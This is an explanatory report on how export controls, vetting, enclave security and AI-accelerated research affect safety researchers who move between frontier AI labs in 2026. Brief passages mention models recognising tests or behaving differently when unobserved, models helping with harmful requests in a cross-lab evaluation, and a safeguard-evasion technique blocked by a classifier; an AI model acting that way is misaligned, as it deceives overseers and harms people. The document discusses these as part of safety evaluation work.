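No published account describes a safety experiment that the order interrupted. When employees told the Times that they were in a "holding pattern", they were talking about the company's dispute with the government. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so someone studying how models plan ahead could probably have used an older one for a couple of weeks.

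Work on Fable's own safeguards was harder to postpone. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Government researchers also tested the old and new safeguards. The order barred foreign staff from using Fable without a licence. Anthropic doesn't say who did the safety work, or whether American employees kept internal access to the models. If they did, their foreign colleagues may have had to hand over tasks when the company most needed the work done.

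### Exporting to someone in the same room

The order could apply to a researcher in San Francisco because of the rule on deemed exports. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A researcher who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen would therefore usually count as Canadian. The rule doesn't apply to U.S. citizens or green card holders, because they aren't considered foreign persons.

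Lawyers disagree about whether using a model amounts to a "release". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't, because a user types a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software generally wasn't an export. Commerce could reply that a determined user can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train a copy on the answers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

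A win for that customer might not help many safety researchers. Harvard Law Review makes an exception for Anthropic employees who use the weights directly, because giving someone the weights probably is a release. If Petra were a foreign person, her interpretability work would make her legal argument for access weaker than that of a customer who only wanted help with a spreadsheet.

However, a release needs a licence only if the technology is controlled. A January 2025 rule would have put the weights of some advanced models on the control list, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. With the June order gone, a foreign researcher generally doesn't need an export licence just to study a frontier model's weights. But the government could impose a new requirement in an afternoon. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence.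 Such letters normally cover dealings with particular buyers, and Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to.

### One licence per person

Even without a special order, some work inside a lab can require a licence. For example, if a researcher tests whether an unreleased model can help someone build a chemical weapon and the model gives a good enough answer, that answer may be controlled technology that the lab has released to the researcher.

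Each licence application covers one foreign person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might be diverted. The lab has to keep the researcher away from the controlled work until officials decide. If a third of Anthropic's 3,000 employees had been foreign persons (a hypothetical share), restoring their access to Fable under the original letter could have taken 1,000 applications.

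Nationality also affects which rules apply. The ordinary export rules have exceptions that let companies release some technology to citizens of partner countries without a licence, but Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Weapons data comes under the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations, and the government's policy under those rules is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. The table shows roughly what Petra would face under the standing rules.

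| Petra's status | Most research | Work that could release controlled civilian technology | Work that could release weapons data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen or permanent resident | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Citizen of a partner country | No licence | An exception may cover her; otherwise the lab may need a licence | The lab may need government approval |
| Chinese citizen without a green card | No licence | The lab may need a licence, with no comparable exception | The government's policy is to refuse |

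Because a lab can't always predict whether a model's answer will fall under the ordinary rules or the arms rules, it may have to keep Chinese nationals off any project designed to draw out weapons-related answers. Most AI research doesn't seek such answers, but testing for dangerous capabilities is a major part of safety work. A Chinese researcher might therefore find it easier to join a team making the model more capable than one testing whether it could help a terrorist.

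### How other industries handle it

Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have employed foreign staff under these rules for decades. They use a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training, and internal compliance checks.

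Just Security proposes that AI labs adapt these plans. Suppose Petra, a Canadian citizen on a work visa, joins a lab. The lab would first identify which of its projects could release controlled technology and confirm her immigration status. For an ordinary job, it would check her name against government lists and give her access to the rest of its systems. To use unreleased models, she would also answer questions about regular travel to countries of concern, contacts there and business ties. If she could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards, the lab would vet her even more closely.

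A factory can protect a controlled blueprint by recording who opens the file. But an AI model can produce controlled information that isn't in any file, so the lab would have to log Petra's questions and the model's answers instead.

A plan like this would let most foreign researchers start most work at once, with only a few jobs waiting for a licence. It wouldn't have exempted Anthropic from the June letter, which required a licence for every foreign person, however well the company had screened them. But a lab that already knows which employees are foreign persons and which systems they use could at least cut off access selectively instead of stopping everyone's work.

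### The same person under a different rule

The June order applied to only two models, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. On 15 June, a Canadian safety researcher at OpenAI could still use OpenAI's newest models, but if she had joined Anthropic that morning, she would have needed a licence to use Fable or Mythos. A Canadian already at Anthropic could have kept studying an older model and needed a licence only when she moved to a project that used one of the two.

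The order probably delayed very few hires. Someone who resigned from a rival on 12 June and served four weeks' notice would have arrived on 10 July, nine days after access returned. But she couldn't have known when she resigned that access would be back by then. An official had told Axios that the restrictions would stay until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks, so a cautious person might have put off the move.

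A licence also probably wouldn't transfer to her new employer, though a clearance often can. The licence permits one company to release its own technology to one person, so a second lab would presumably have to apply for its own. Changing jobs can also delay her green card, because the new employer often has to repeat part of the sponsorship process, and she remains a foreign person for longer.

Other labs took the threat seriously. Officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models, but the industry's objections kept the ban out of the executive order of 2 June, according to Just Security, which cites The Information. A CNN report carried by KRDO also found that officials had discussed a ban but never put it in a draft. After the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to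 the government that staying ahead depends on hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI.

### Should nationality count?

Supporters of limits argue that foreign governments can pressure their citizens and that vetting won't reliably reveal it. Several Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a security weakness and alleged that some pass secrets to Beijing, Mint reported. A group of senators made a similar case about the US national laboratories, where officials had approved as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals for access in recent years. The senators called the vetting insufficient and wanted the access to end, according to The Washington Times (2026). A nationality rule is also quick to apply, which matters if a lab must tighten security within days.

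The June order was much broader than this argument supports. Lutnick named the military intelligence services of China and Russia as the danger, but the order treated Canadian and British researchers the same as Chinese ones. It also missed Chinese citizens with permanent residence, whom the senators worry about, because they aren't foreign persons under export law. The senators left this group out of their figure of 3,200 but thought it could number in the thousands.

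Critics also expect broad limits to drive researchers away. China recruits scientists through programs such as Qiming, and has approached leading researchers who have no ties to the country, according to Just Security. American labs could lose many people because a large share of their workforce is foreign, but it is unclear how many would leave. The June order was too brief to show this, and there is no public evidence that anyone quit Anthropic or turned down a job there because of it. A permanent ban would be a much stronger reason to leave. Restrictions may also make a lab less secure if staff try to get around them. One critic warned that a blunt rule could "fracture teams" and lead to workarounds that are harder to see, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

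Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has asked the administration how it will avoid cutting off foreign employees who pose no real risk, Fortune (2026) reported. Even without a government order, hiring managers could make the problem worse if they fear another letter like June's and quietly prefer candidates who don't seem foreign. Federal law generally forbids employers to reject American citizens because of where they were born, but a Chinese-born researcher with a US passport could still miss out on a job because of a rule that never applied to her.

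## Do safety researchers from rival labs get less trust and less access?

Safety researchers from rival labs probably don't get less trust or access as a rule, though the evidence is thin. The best-known safety researchers who moved between frontier labs went straight into responsible jobs, and there is no public case of a lab keeping one of them off sensitive work because of a previous employer. But labs don't publish who has access to what, and the moves that make the news mostly involve senior people. A new hire's access probably depends much more on the kind of work she does than on where she used to work.

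### What each kind of safety work needs

Some safety research requires almost no access to secret information. A researcher can work on theory using published papers, or test an idea on one of the many models whose weights anyone can download.

Evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, often need more access. A tester can reach a public model through an ordinary developer account, but she needs the lab's permission to test an unreleased one. She may also want the private reasoning the model writes before it answers. Without it, she might see a harmless answer and miss signs that the model had recognised the test.

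Alignment training is further training that changes a model's behaviour. One technique, rule-based rewards, scores a model's answers against written rules during training. Someone adding these scores to a new model has to know what else the lab is rewarding, because a rule that favours caution could work against a reward for finishing tasks. Those other rewards are part of the training recipe, which is among a lab's most valuable secrets.

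Interpretability researchers usually need the weights themselves, or at least a system that records what happens inside the model as it runs.

| Safety work | Access it needs | What a newcomer can do before getting it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, and experiments on published models | Papers and downloadable models | Nearly everything |
| Evaluations | Unreleased models, sometimes with their private reasoning and without the usual filters | Build tests and try them on public models |
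| Alignment training | Training recipes, data and computing power | Try methods on small or downloadable models |
| Interpretability | Weights, or recordings of a model's internal activity | Study small or downloadable models |

This is a rough guide based on the work itself, and a particular lab's rules could differ. The substitutes in the last column are imperfect. For example, if Petra wants to know why her lab's newest model behaves differently when it appears that nobody is watching, a small public model that never does this won't help her much.

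### Interpretability under the strictest rules

Strict security could make work hard for some safety staff. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would keep a lab's most protected models in "Weight Enclaves", isolated sections of a network that has no internet connection. Interpretability researchers would have to work there too, and they couldn't write and try out code interactively because only tested and signed code may run.

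Interpretability researchers often run many small experiments. Petra notices an odd pattern, changes a line of code to look at an earlier part of the model, switches off a few components and looks again. Suppose she normally runs 15 of these experiments a day, but testing and signing each program now takes two hours. If every experiment depends on the last, she can run at most four in an eight-hour day.

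The lab could help by approving one flexible tool that lets her choose which parts of the model to inspect. That might worry the security team. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone could smuggle out data by combining several approved operations, and they don't yet know whether the necessary safeguards will work for some workloads, including interpretability.

Getting results out could be slow too. The draft calls for a physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave, so that a thief couldn't send out the weights even after defeating the other protections. Recordings of a model's internal activity can be very large, so Petra might have to do most of her analysis inside the enclave or wait for someone to carry out an encrypted drive.

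Evaluators and alignment researchers could do some of their work outside the enclaves, where the draft allows quicker experiments, but they would still be in a Red Zone and so would need SenL-5 vetting or an escort. Two authorised people would also have to be present at all times. An escorted newcomer presumably wouldn't count as one of them, so on a strict reading she would need two colleagues in the room. If she spent six hours there each working day for eight weeks, they would spend a combined 480 hours with her, although they could probably do their own work or escort several newcomers at once.

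These rules don't single out people from rival labs. Sensitivity levels depend on the job, so a colleague with ten years at the lab would need the same level as Petra to do the same work. He would probably have it already, which gives him an advantage over any newcomer. The strictest rules cover only models above a capability threshold set by the lab, so Petra could begin with an older model if it was similar enough to the one she was hired to study. The draft also allows provisional access during vetting if the lab adds other safeguards.

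### Leike, Vallone and Scandinaro

If labs generally distrusted safety researchers from competitors, they would be unlikely to give them the jobs that three well-known people got.

Jan Leike left OpenAI and joined Anthropic in May 2024. He said he would work on "scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and automated alignment research", according to The Verge. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check. Weak-to-strong generalization is about whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model well. Much of this research involves training models, so it would have been hard for him to do with only published information.

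The Verge described the new job as similar to his old one, which is some evidence that he wasn't kept away from his previous subject for long. So little time passed between the two jobs that any deep background check would have had to start before he resigned or continue after he arrived.

Andrea Vallone's move from OpenAI to Anthropic became public in January 2026. She had spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded the team that worked on how its models should behave and contributed to GPT-4, GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models, according to The Decoder. She also helped develop rule-based rewards. At Anthropic she joined the alignment team under Leike, another former OpenAI researcher, according to a Verge report carried by techyes.

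We don't know exactly how long Vallone's move took. She had written about her OpenAI work in the past tense a couple of months before the news of her new job. Even if we knew the length of the gap, we couldn't conclude from it that vetting was the cause.

Dylan Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called him "by far the best candidate" for head of preparedness, The Decoder reported. When Altman advertised the job, he mentioned the safety of systems that can improve themselves, according to Fortune (2025). Preparing OpenAI for the dangers of its next models would probably require Scandinaro to learn a good deal about them before release.

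Scandinaro's case is probably the best evidence of the three. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, so managers there may hardly think of someone from OpenAI as an outsider. OpenAI had less reason to think of Anthropic staff that way, yet it gave Scandinaro, who came from its main competitor, one of its most important safety jobs.

Still, a job title only describes what someone is responsible for. A head of preparedness might read other people's test results and never open a training recipe. Leike could have spent his first three months on public models while waiting for permission to use better ones. Nobody has published what access any of the three had in their first weeks.

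### Who makes the news?

All three were also well placed to get access. Senior candidates can ask about it before they accept, and a lab that badly wants to hire them has good reason to agree. Petra might not think to ask, or might mistake a recruiter's vague promise for a commitment.

The best counter-example to the worry about less senior people is Jacob Coxon, who worked outside safety research. He was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He had joined Anthropic earlier that year, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. So within about eight months of joining, a researcher from Anthropic's closest rival was doing the same kind of work he had done there, in one of the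 most commercially sensitive parts of the company.

Coxon may have had access to some pretraining projects and not others. But if Anthropic does restrict researchers who come from competitors, pretraining is an obvious place to start, and the company evidently didn't keep him out of it altogether.

There seems to be no similar account from a junior safety researcher. Even Coxon became well known only because he attacked both companies as he left, in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). A researcher who moves quietly and waits two months for access to a project doesn't attract reporters. She has probably also signed a confidentiality agreement, and complaining that she can't join a secret project might reveal that it exists.

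Lists of departures have the same problem. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* covers people who left with public warnings, including Leike and Coxon. It helps explain why some researchers lose faith in a lab, but it doesn't show how the next lab treats an ordinary new hire, because it includes only people who spoke out.

Three cases are too few to show how labs generally treat safety researchers from rivals. If labs seriously restricted half of these researchers, three hires picked at random would still all avoid the restrictions one time in eight. These three were also unusually senior, so their good treatment is even weaker evidence about everyone else. It does rule out a strict policy of never trusting people from competitors, and it makes a milder bias against senior hires from rivals seem less likely.

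Labs could also distrust a researcher for reasons that have little to do with competition. Someone who left her last employer in protest might do it again, and a lab may worry about what she would say in public if she learned too much. Coxon, for example, chose Anthropic partly for its reputation on safety and then denounced it. Labs also have conflicts with their existing safety staff. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. We don't know why, so we can't count the firings as evidence about rival hires either way.

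### How far labs trust outsiders

Labs have occasionally let one another's safety teams examine their models. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, an exercise that OpenAI (2025) called the first of its kind.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and compared them with two of its own. An AI agent built on Claude did much of the work. It held thousands of simulated conversations with the models and tried to draw out bad behaviour, such as helping someone plan an attack. The two companies exchanged results before publishing to avoid serious misunderstandings.

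The results suggest that the testers were willing to be fair to a competitor. In these simulations, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with harmful requests.

But the access was modest. Both labs used each other's public models through the same kind of API access that a paying developer gets, and each relaxed some of its models' safety filters for the other. The Anthropic team couldn't run tests that depend on a model's private reasoning. Bowman and colleagues also avoided precise numerical comparisons, partly because they had more access to their own models and more experience with them.

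This is a fairly encouraging precedent for evaluators who change labs. OpenAI trusted people who still worked for Anthropic to probe its public models with some protections off, so it would be strange to trust the same people less once they had joined OpenAI and signed its confidentiality agreement. The exercise is nearly irrelevant to interpretability researchers, since neither company gave the other its weights.

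Anthropic later gave much deeper access to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's summary, reprinted in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, they interviewed employees and saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power, as well as test scores for internal models and forecasts for future ones.

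Anthropic showed METR's reviewers the private version of its August risk report, and they could also disagree with the company in public. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report understated how much progress had sped up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

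The public saw much less than METR did, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence removed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

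So Anthropic was willing to show outsiders some of its most sensitive data, and mainly feared that the data would reach competitors. METR was a fairly safe choice because it doesn't build frontier models and takes no payment from the labs for its evaluations, although they give it model access and free usage. A researcher hired from a rival is in a less comfortable position, because she still has friends there and may one day go back. That gives a manager reason to hesitate, even if he doesn't doubt her honesty.

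Coxon had left OpenAI only months earlier, but his job at Anthropic probably required him to know some of the things about pretraining that Anthropic wouldn't let METR publish. If so, Anthropic treated a recent hire from a rival as an insider, at least for his own work.

### Analysts and inventors who changed firms

Other industries have better data on people who join competitors, but the studies measure performance and the spread of ideas, which relate only indirectly to trust.

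*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Stars were analysts who appeared in a trade magazine's annual rankings, which were based on a survey of investors about whose research they valued. Stars who changed banks performed worse for at least five years afterwards. An earlier article, *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004), put the average decline at about 20%.

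The decline was worst for star analysts who moved alone or joined a weaker bank. Those who brought colleagues with them did much better. This suggests that the analysts had relied on their teams and their old bank's resources, and losing that support would explain the decline even if the new bank trusted them.

The same could easily happen at an AI lab. Suppose Petra published four strong results in her last year at her old lab and only two in her first year at the new one. The drop might be due to losing the engineer who used to fix her tools within an hour, though an outsider might suspect that the new lab was keeping things from her. She would probably recover faster if three of her old teammates had come with her, but hiring them all would raise more concern among the new lab's lawyers.

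Research on inventors provides evidence on whether firms let new hires use what they know. Singh and Agrawal's *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011) compared how often companies cited inventors' old patents before and after hiring them, using similar patents whose inventors hadn't moved as a baseline. The hiring company's use of the recruit's earlier inventions rose by about 219% on average. Almost half of the increase came from recruits building on their own previous work.

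The firms in this study clearly let new inventors work on at least some of what they had done before. The recruits also remained important to the use of their old ideas for a surprisingly long time, so their colleagues didn't simply take the ideas over. If that is true of safety research as well, a long quarantine would seriously limit a lab's use of its recruits' earlier ideas.

Neither study closely matches Petra's situation. Patents are public, so a recruit can cite an old one without revealing anything. Stock analysts publish their reports and don't work under rules that limit which projects they can see. The studies make it less surprising that newcomers struggle at first and that firms want their expertise, but they can't show how a security team would treat her.

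### Telling the causes apart

Suppose Petra moved from a rival lab six weeks ago and still can't open the project she came to work on. The lab may be restricting her because of her old employer, but there are at least three other possible causes. The lab may make every newcomer wait. Her role may require the model weights, which the lab lets almost no one access. Or she may be a foreign person, and the lab may be worried about another export order like the one of June 2026.

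A lab could separate these with records it probably already has. For each researcher, it would need her start date, her previous employer, her role, whether she counts as a foreign person, and when she requested and received access to each restricted project. It could then compare people who differ in only one respect.

| Possible cause | People to compare |
|---|---|
| Coming from a rival | A rival hire and a university hire with similar experience, who join the same team in the same month |
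| Being new | A university hire and a colleague transferring from another team, who need the same project |
| Role | An interpretability researcher and an evaluator who joined at the same time from similar jobs |
| Nationality | A US citizen and a foreign person with the same job and background |

Simple averages of how long researchers wait for access could be very misleading. Suppose a lab makes interpretability researchers wait 50 days for full access and evaluators wait 10, wherever they come from. If 80% of the researchers from rivals do interpretability and the rest are evaluators, they wait 42 days on average. If only 30% of those from universities do interpretability, their average is 22 days. The rival hires wait almost twice as long on average, even though the lab treats people in the same job identically. This could happen in practice because labs have good reason to hire experienced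 people from competitors for their most sensitive jobs.

The records would need to include refused and abandoned access requests as well as successful ones. Otherwise, the figures would leave out a researcher who gave up after three months, and the lab would look faster at granting access than it is. Even complete records would miss projects that nobody told her about. The lab could find some of those by asking each team, a year later, which newcomers it would have liked to include from the start.

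Recording which researchers had publicly criticised a former employer would also help. Safety researchers sometimes leave a lab because they disagree with it, so a manager's wariness of critics could be mistaken for wariness of people from rival labs.

A lab might hire only a dozen safety researchers from competitors in a year, and perhaps two would have a close match from a university, which is too few for a reliable comparison. Several labs could pool their figures, or one lab could run an experiment. It could give 100 managers the same ten invented access requests, randomly varying only the applicant's last employer. If managers approved 80% of the requests from university researchers and 60% of those from a rival's researchers, role or nationality would be unlikely to explain the difference. Managers may approve invented requests more readily than real ones, so the lab would still want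 to check its access logs.

An outside evaluator with employee-like access could compare the waiting times and publish only the averages, which would be of very little use to a competitor. KSL reported that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have both backed the idea of independent evaluators inside the labs, and that Altman specifically backed giving them employee-like access.

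## How much does the delay matter if AI progress is fast?

An eight-week delay matters much more if a safety researcher has six months of important work ahead of her than if she has two years. Some people expect a short, decisive period in which AI systems take over most AI research, and think safety work inside the leading lab would matter most then. If they're right, vetting could take up much of the time in which a new hire might help, especially if the leading lab tightens its checks during the same period.

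Suppose Petra has to wait eight weeks for vetting and access approvals before she can start the work she came to do. The table assumes that the decisive period starts on the same day as her wait and that every week of it matters equally. For comparison, it includes the two days a clearance transfer can take and the 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance.

| Delay | Share of a two-year period | Share of a one-year period | Share of a six-month period |
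|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 8 weeks | 8% | 15% | 31% |
| 243 days | 33% | 67% | More than all of it |

If the period lasts six months, the clearance arrives two months after it has ended.

### How fast is progress now?

The shorter periods look more plausible than they did a year ago. METR estimated in November 2026 that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported.

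METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. It saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about this several times during the study. It also acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the public version had several plausible interpretations.

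Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Such an extrapolation can easily be wrong, but recent forecasts have been too conservative. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

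When research is faster, someone misses more progress during the same delay. In an eight-week wait, Petra would miss eight weeks of progress at the old pace. At METR's estimate of 1.9 times that pace, she would miss progress that used to take about 15 weeks.

Adding the extra progress Petra misses to the effect of a shorter decisive period would count the same loss twice. Suppose the period ends when models reach a level that was two years away at the old pace. At 1.9 times that pace, they get there in about 55 weeks, so Petra's wait takes up 15% of the period instead of 8%.

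A wait could also keep Petra from using the best research tools. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. By these figures, if Petra had to use Mythos 5 while she waited, she would get about as much done in eight weeks as she would in four with the internal model. The figures come from informal Slack polls and interviews, and people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

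### Why labs can't improvise a vetting program

The SL5 Task Force's target for switching to its highest security level is six months, as long as the shortest period in the table. A lab that waited for the decisive period to begin might finish tightening its security only as the period ended, and everyone it hired during the switch would join while its security system was still incomplete.

Even six months is realistic only if the lab has already done the slow preparation. Thiergart and colleagues warn that labs can't retrofit these capabilities once the need becomes urgent, so their first draft concentrates on requirements that take years to plan. For example, a protected room needs continuous walls, shielding against radio signals and interlocking doors, all of which are easier to include from the start than to add to an ordinary office.

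Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that vetting programs also take a long time to set up. A lab has to find and vet investigators, decide who rules on doubtful cases, work out what the law allows in each place where it has staff, and perhaps negotiate with the government. It also needs enough SenL-5 staff to escort newcomers, who will otherwise have to wait for escorts however fast the investigators work.

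### Would she have been useful in time?

Even without vetting, Petra couldn't contribute from the first day of the decisive period. Say she accepts an offer that day, works four weeks' notice at her old lab and then needs six weeks to learn the new lab's code and tools. The table shows how many weeks she has left for useful research at the new lab, assuming the eight-week wait begins when she arrives.

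| Length of the decisive period | No vetting | Vetting first, then learning | Learning during vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 weeks | 16 | 8 | 14 |
| 104 weeks | 94 | 86 | 92 |

In a 26-week period, the eight-week vetting wait takes up 31% of the time but halves a new hire's useful weeks, from 16 to eight, because notice and learning take up the other ten. In a 12-week period, she would have had only two useful weeks even without vetting, so the wait makes little difference. The delay matters most when the period is long enough for a new hire to contribute but short enough that the wait removes much of her useful time.

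If Petra can learn while she waits, she loses only two weeks of the 26-week period. That depends on how much of the relevant code and tools the lab lets her see in the meantime.

### Who else could do the work?

A lab in a hurry might also reassign its existing staff. Anthropic first moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run its models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. These employees already have accounts and colleagues there, and probably much of the access they need.

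Many of them probably know less about safety research than Petra does. An engineer who has spent three years making training faster could make a monitoring system reliable fairly soon, but he might need months to learn to judge whether an interpretability result is real. So the lab loses more by keeping Petra waiting if she has a rare skill than if she is one more good engineer.

AI systems may be able to do some of the work too. In Cotra's simple model, research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments. If a lab's computing power is fixed, its output rises with the square root of its labour, so it needs nine times the labour to make discoveries three times as fast. If safety research worked the same way, adding one person to a team of 100 would raise the team's output by only about 0.5%.

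But that model treats researchers as interchangeable. If AI can run the experiments but people still have to decide which are worth running, good judgement becomes scarcer as AI gets faster, and Petra's absence matters more. If AI can supply the judgement as well, her absence matters much less. It's hard to say which is closer to the truth, and the answer could change within a year.

Petra could also help without joining. She could write a paper at her old lab on a new method for detecting deception, which would be useful to every lab. But she couldn't easily advise on a model she isn't allowed to study. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have access much like an employee's. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that labs aren't giving evaluators all of that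 access, because the labs have intellectual property to hide. A competitor's employee would very likely get less access than the evaluators do.

### What a theft would cost

Weak security could take more time away from safety researchers than strict vetting does. A lab that is six months ahead can use part of that lead for safety work. If a rival steals its methods, the lead shrinks, and the lab may feel it has to hurry. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think stolen insights could save an adversary years of work.

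Suppose the leading lab has 500 safety staff and a 26-week lead, and it plans to use the whole lead for safety work. It hires 50 more people and loses 400 person-weeks of work because each waits eight weeks for vetting. A theft that halved the lead would take 13 weeks from each of the 500 existing staff, or 6,500 person-weeks. Vetting would therefore save time overall if it reduced the chance of such a theft by more than about six percentage points.

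That is a high threshold for checks on 50 newcomers to meet, since a thief could also be a long-serving employee or an outside hacker. If the newcomers did half their normal work while they waited, the threshold would fall to about three points. The estimate counts only lost working time, but a stolen model could do a great deal of harm in other ways, which is a further reason to vet people.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

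On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if safety progress by January wasn't good enough, WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

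The security work Mathur describes is technical. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters, fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues and begun to replace outside software with its own. Mathur doesn't mention new checks on staff. But the company plans to move more of its research into similarly secure environments to protect its algorithmic secrets, so someone who joins next spring may find more of that research off limits than someone who joined last spring did.

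Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. Tech Trenches still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic told investors in its October stock-market filing that it was delaying a model to guard against theft of its weights, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

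Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that delaying one training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. The delay still gives safety and security staff six more weeks to prepare for that model.

Anthropic's experimental 14-day waiting period may matter more. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it to improve future models, but can use it for safety work once it has cleared the model for internal use. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, though Lifland estimates delays of about two to four weeks for similar milestones. The rule gives safety researchers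 a head start, but a newcomer still waiting for access would miss all 14 days of it.

How much such gains matter depends on how much safety work remains. Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If so, eight weeks of a good researcher's work is worth having. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. In that case, getting Petra through vetting faster would hardly change the outcome, unless she helped persuade people to slow down.

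### Join early, or wait?

Petra could move now to the lab she thinks is most likely to take the lead, or stay where she is until the leader is clear. Suppose she expects a decisive 26-week period, and gives the other lab a 50% chance of leading when it begins and her own lab 20%. If she already works at the leading lab on the first day, she has all 26 weeks for useful work. Otherwise, she moves then and has eight weeks left after notice, vetting and learning the job.

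Moving now therefore gains her 18 weeks in an extra 30% of cases, or 5.4 weeks on average. She loses 14 weeks of ordinary work, eight to vetting and six to learning. So she should move now if a week of work at the leading lab in the decisive period is worth more than about 2.6 ordinary weeks. If she put the odds at 35% and 30%, that week would have to be worth more than about 16 ordinary weeks.

The case for moving early therefore depends heavily on whether she can predict which lab will lead. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes the leader hard to predict. The lab could also change after she arrives. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company founded on the fear that AI could end humanity, now worth $1 trillion on the stock market and losing allies who helped build it. Someone who joined it for its attitude to safety might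 now regret the choice, and moving again would mean another round of checks.

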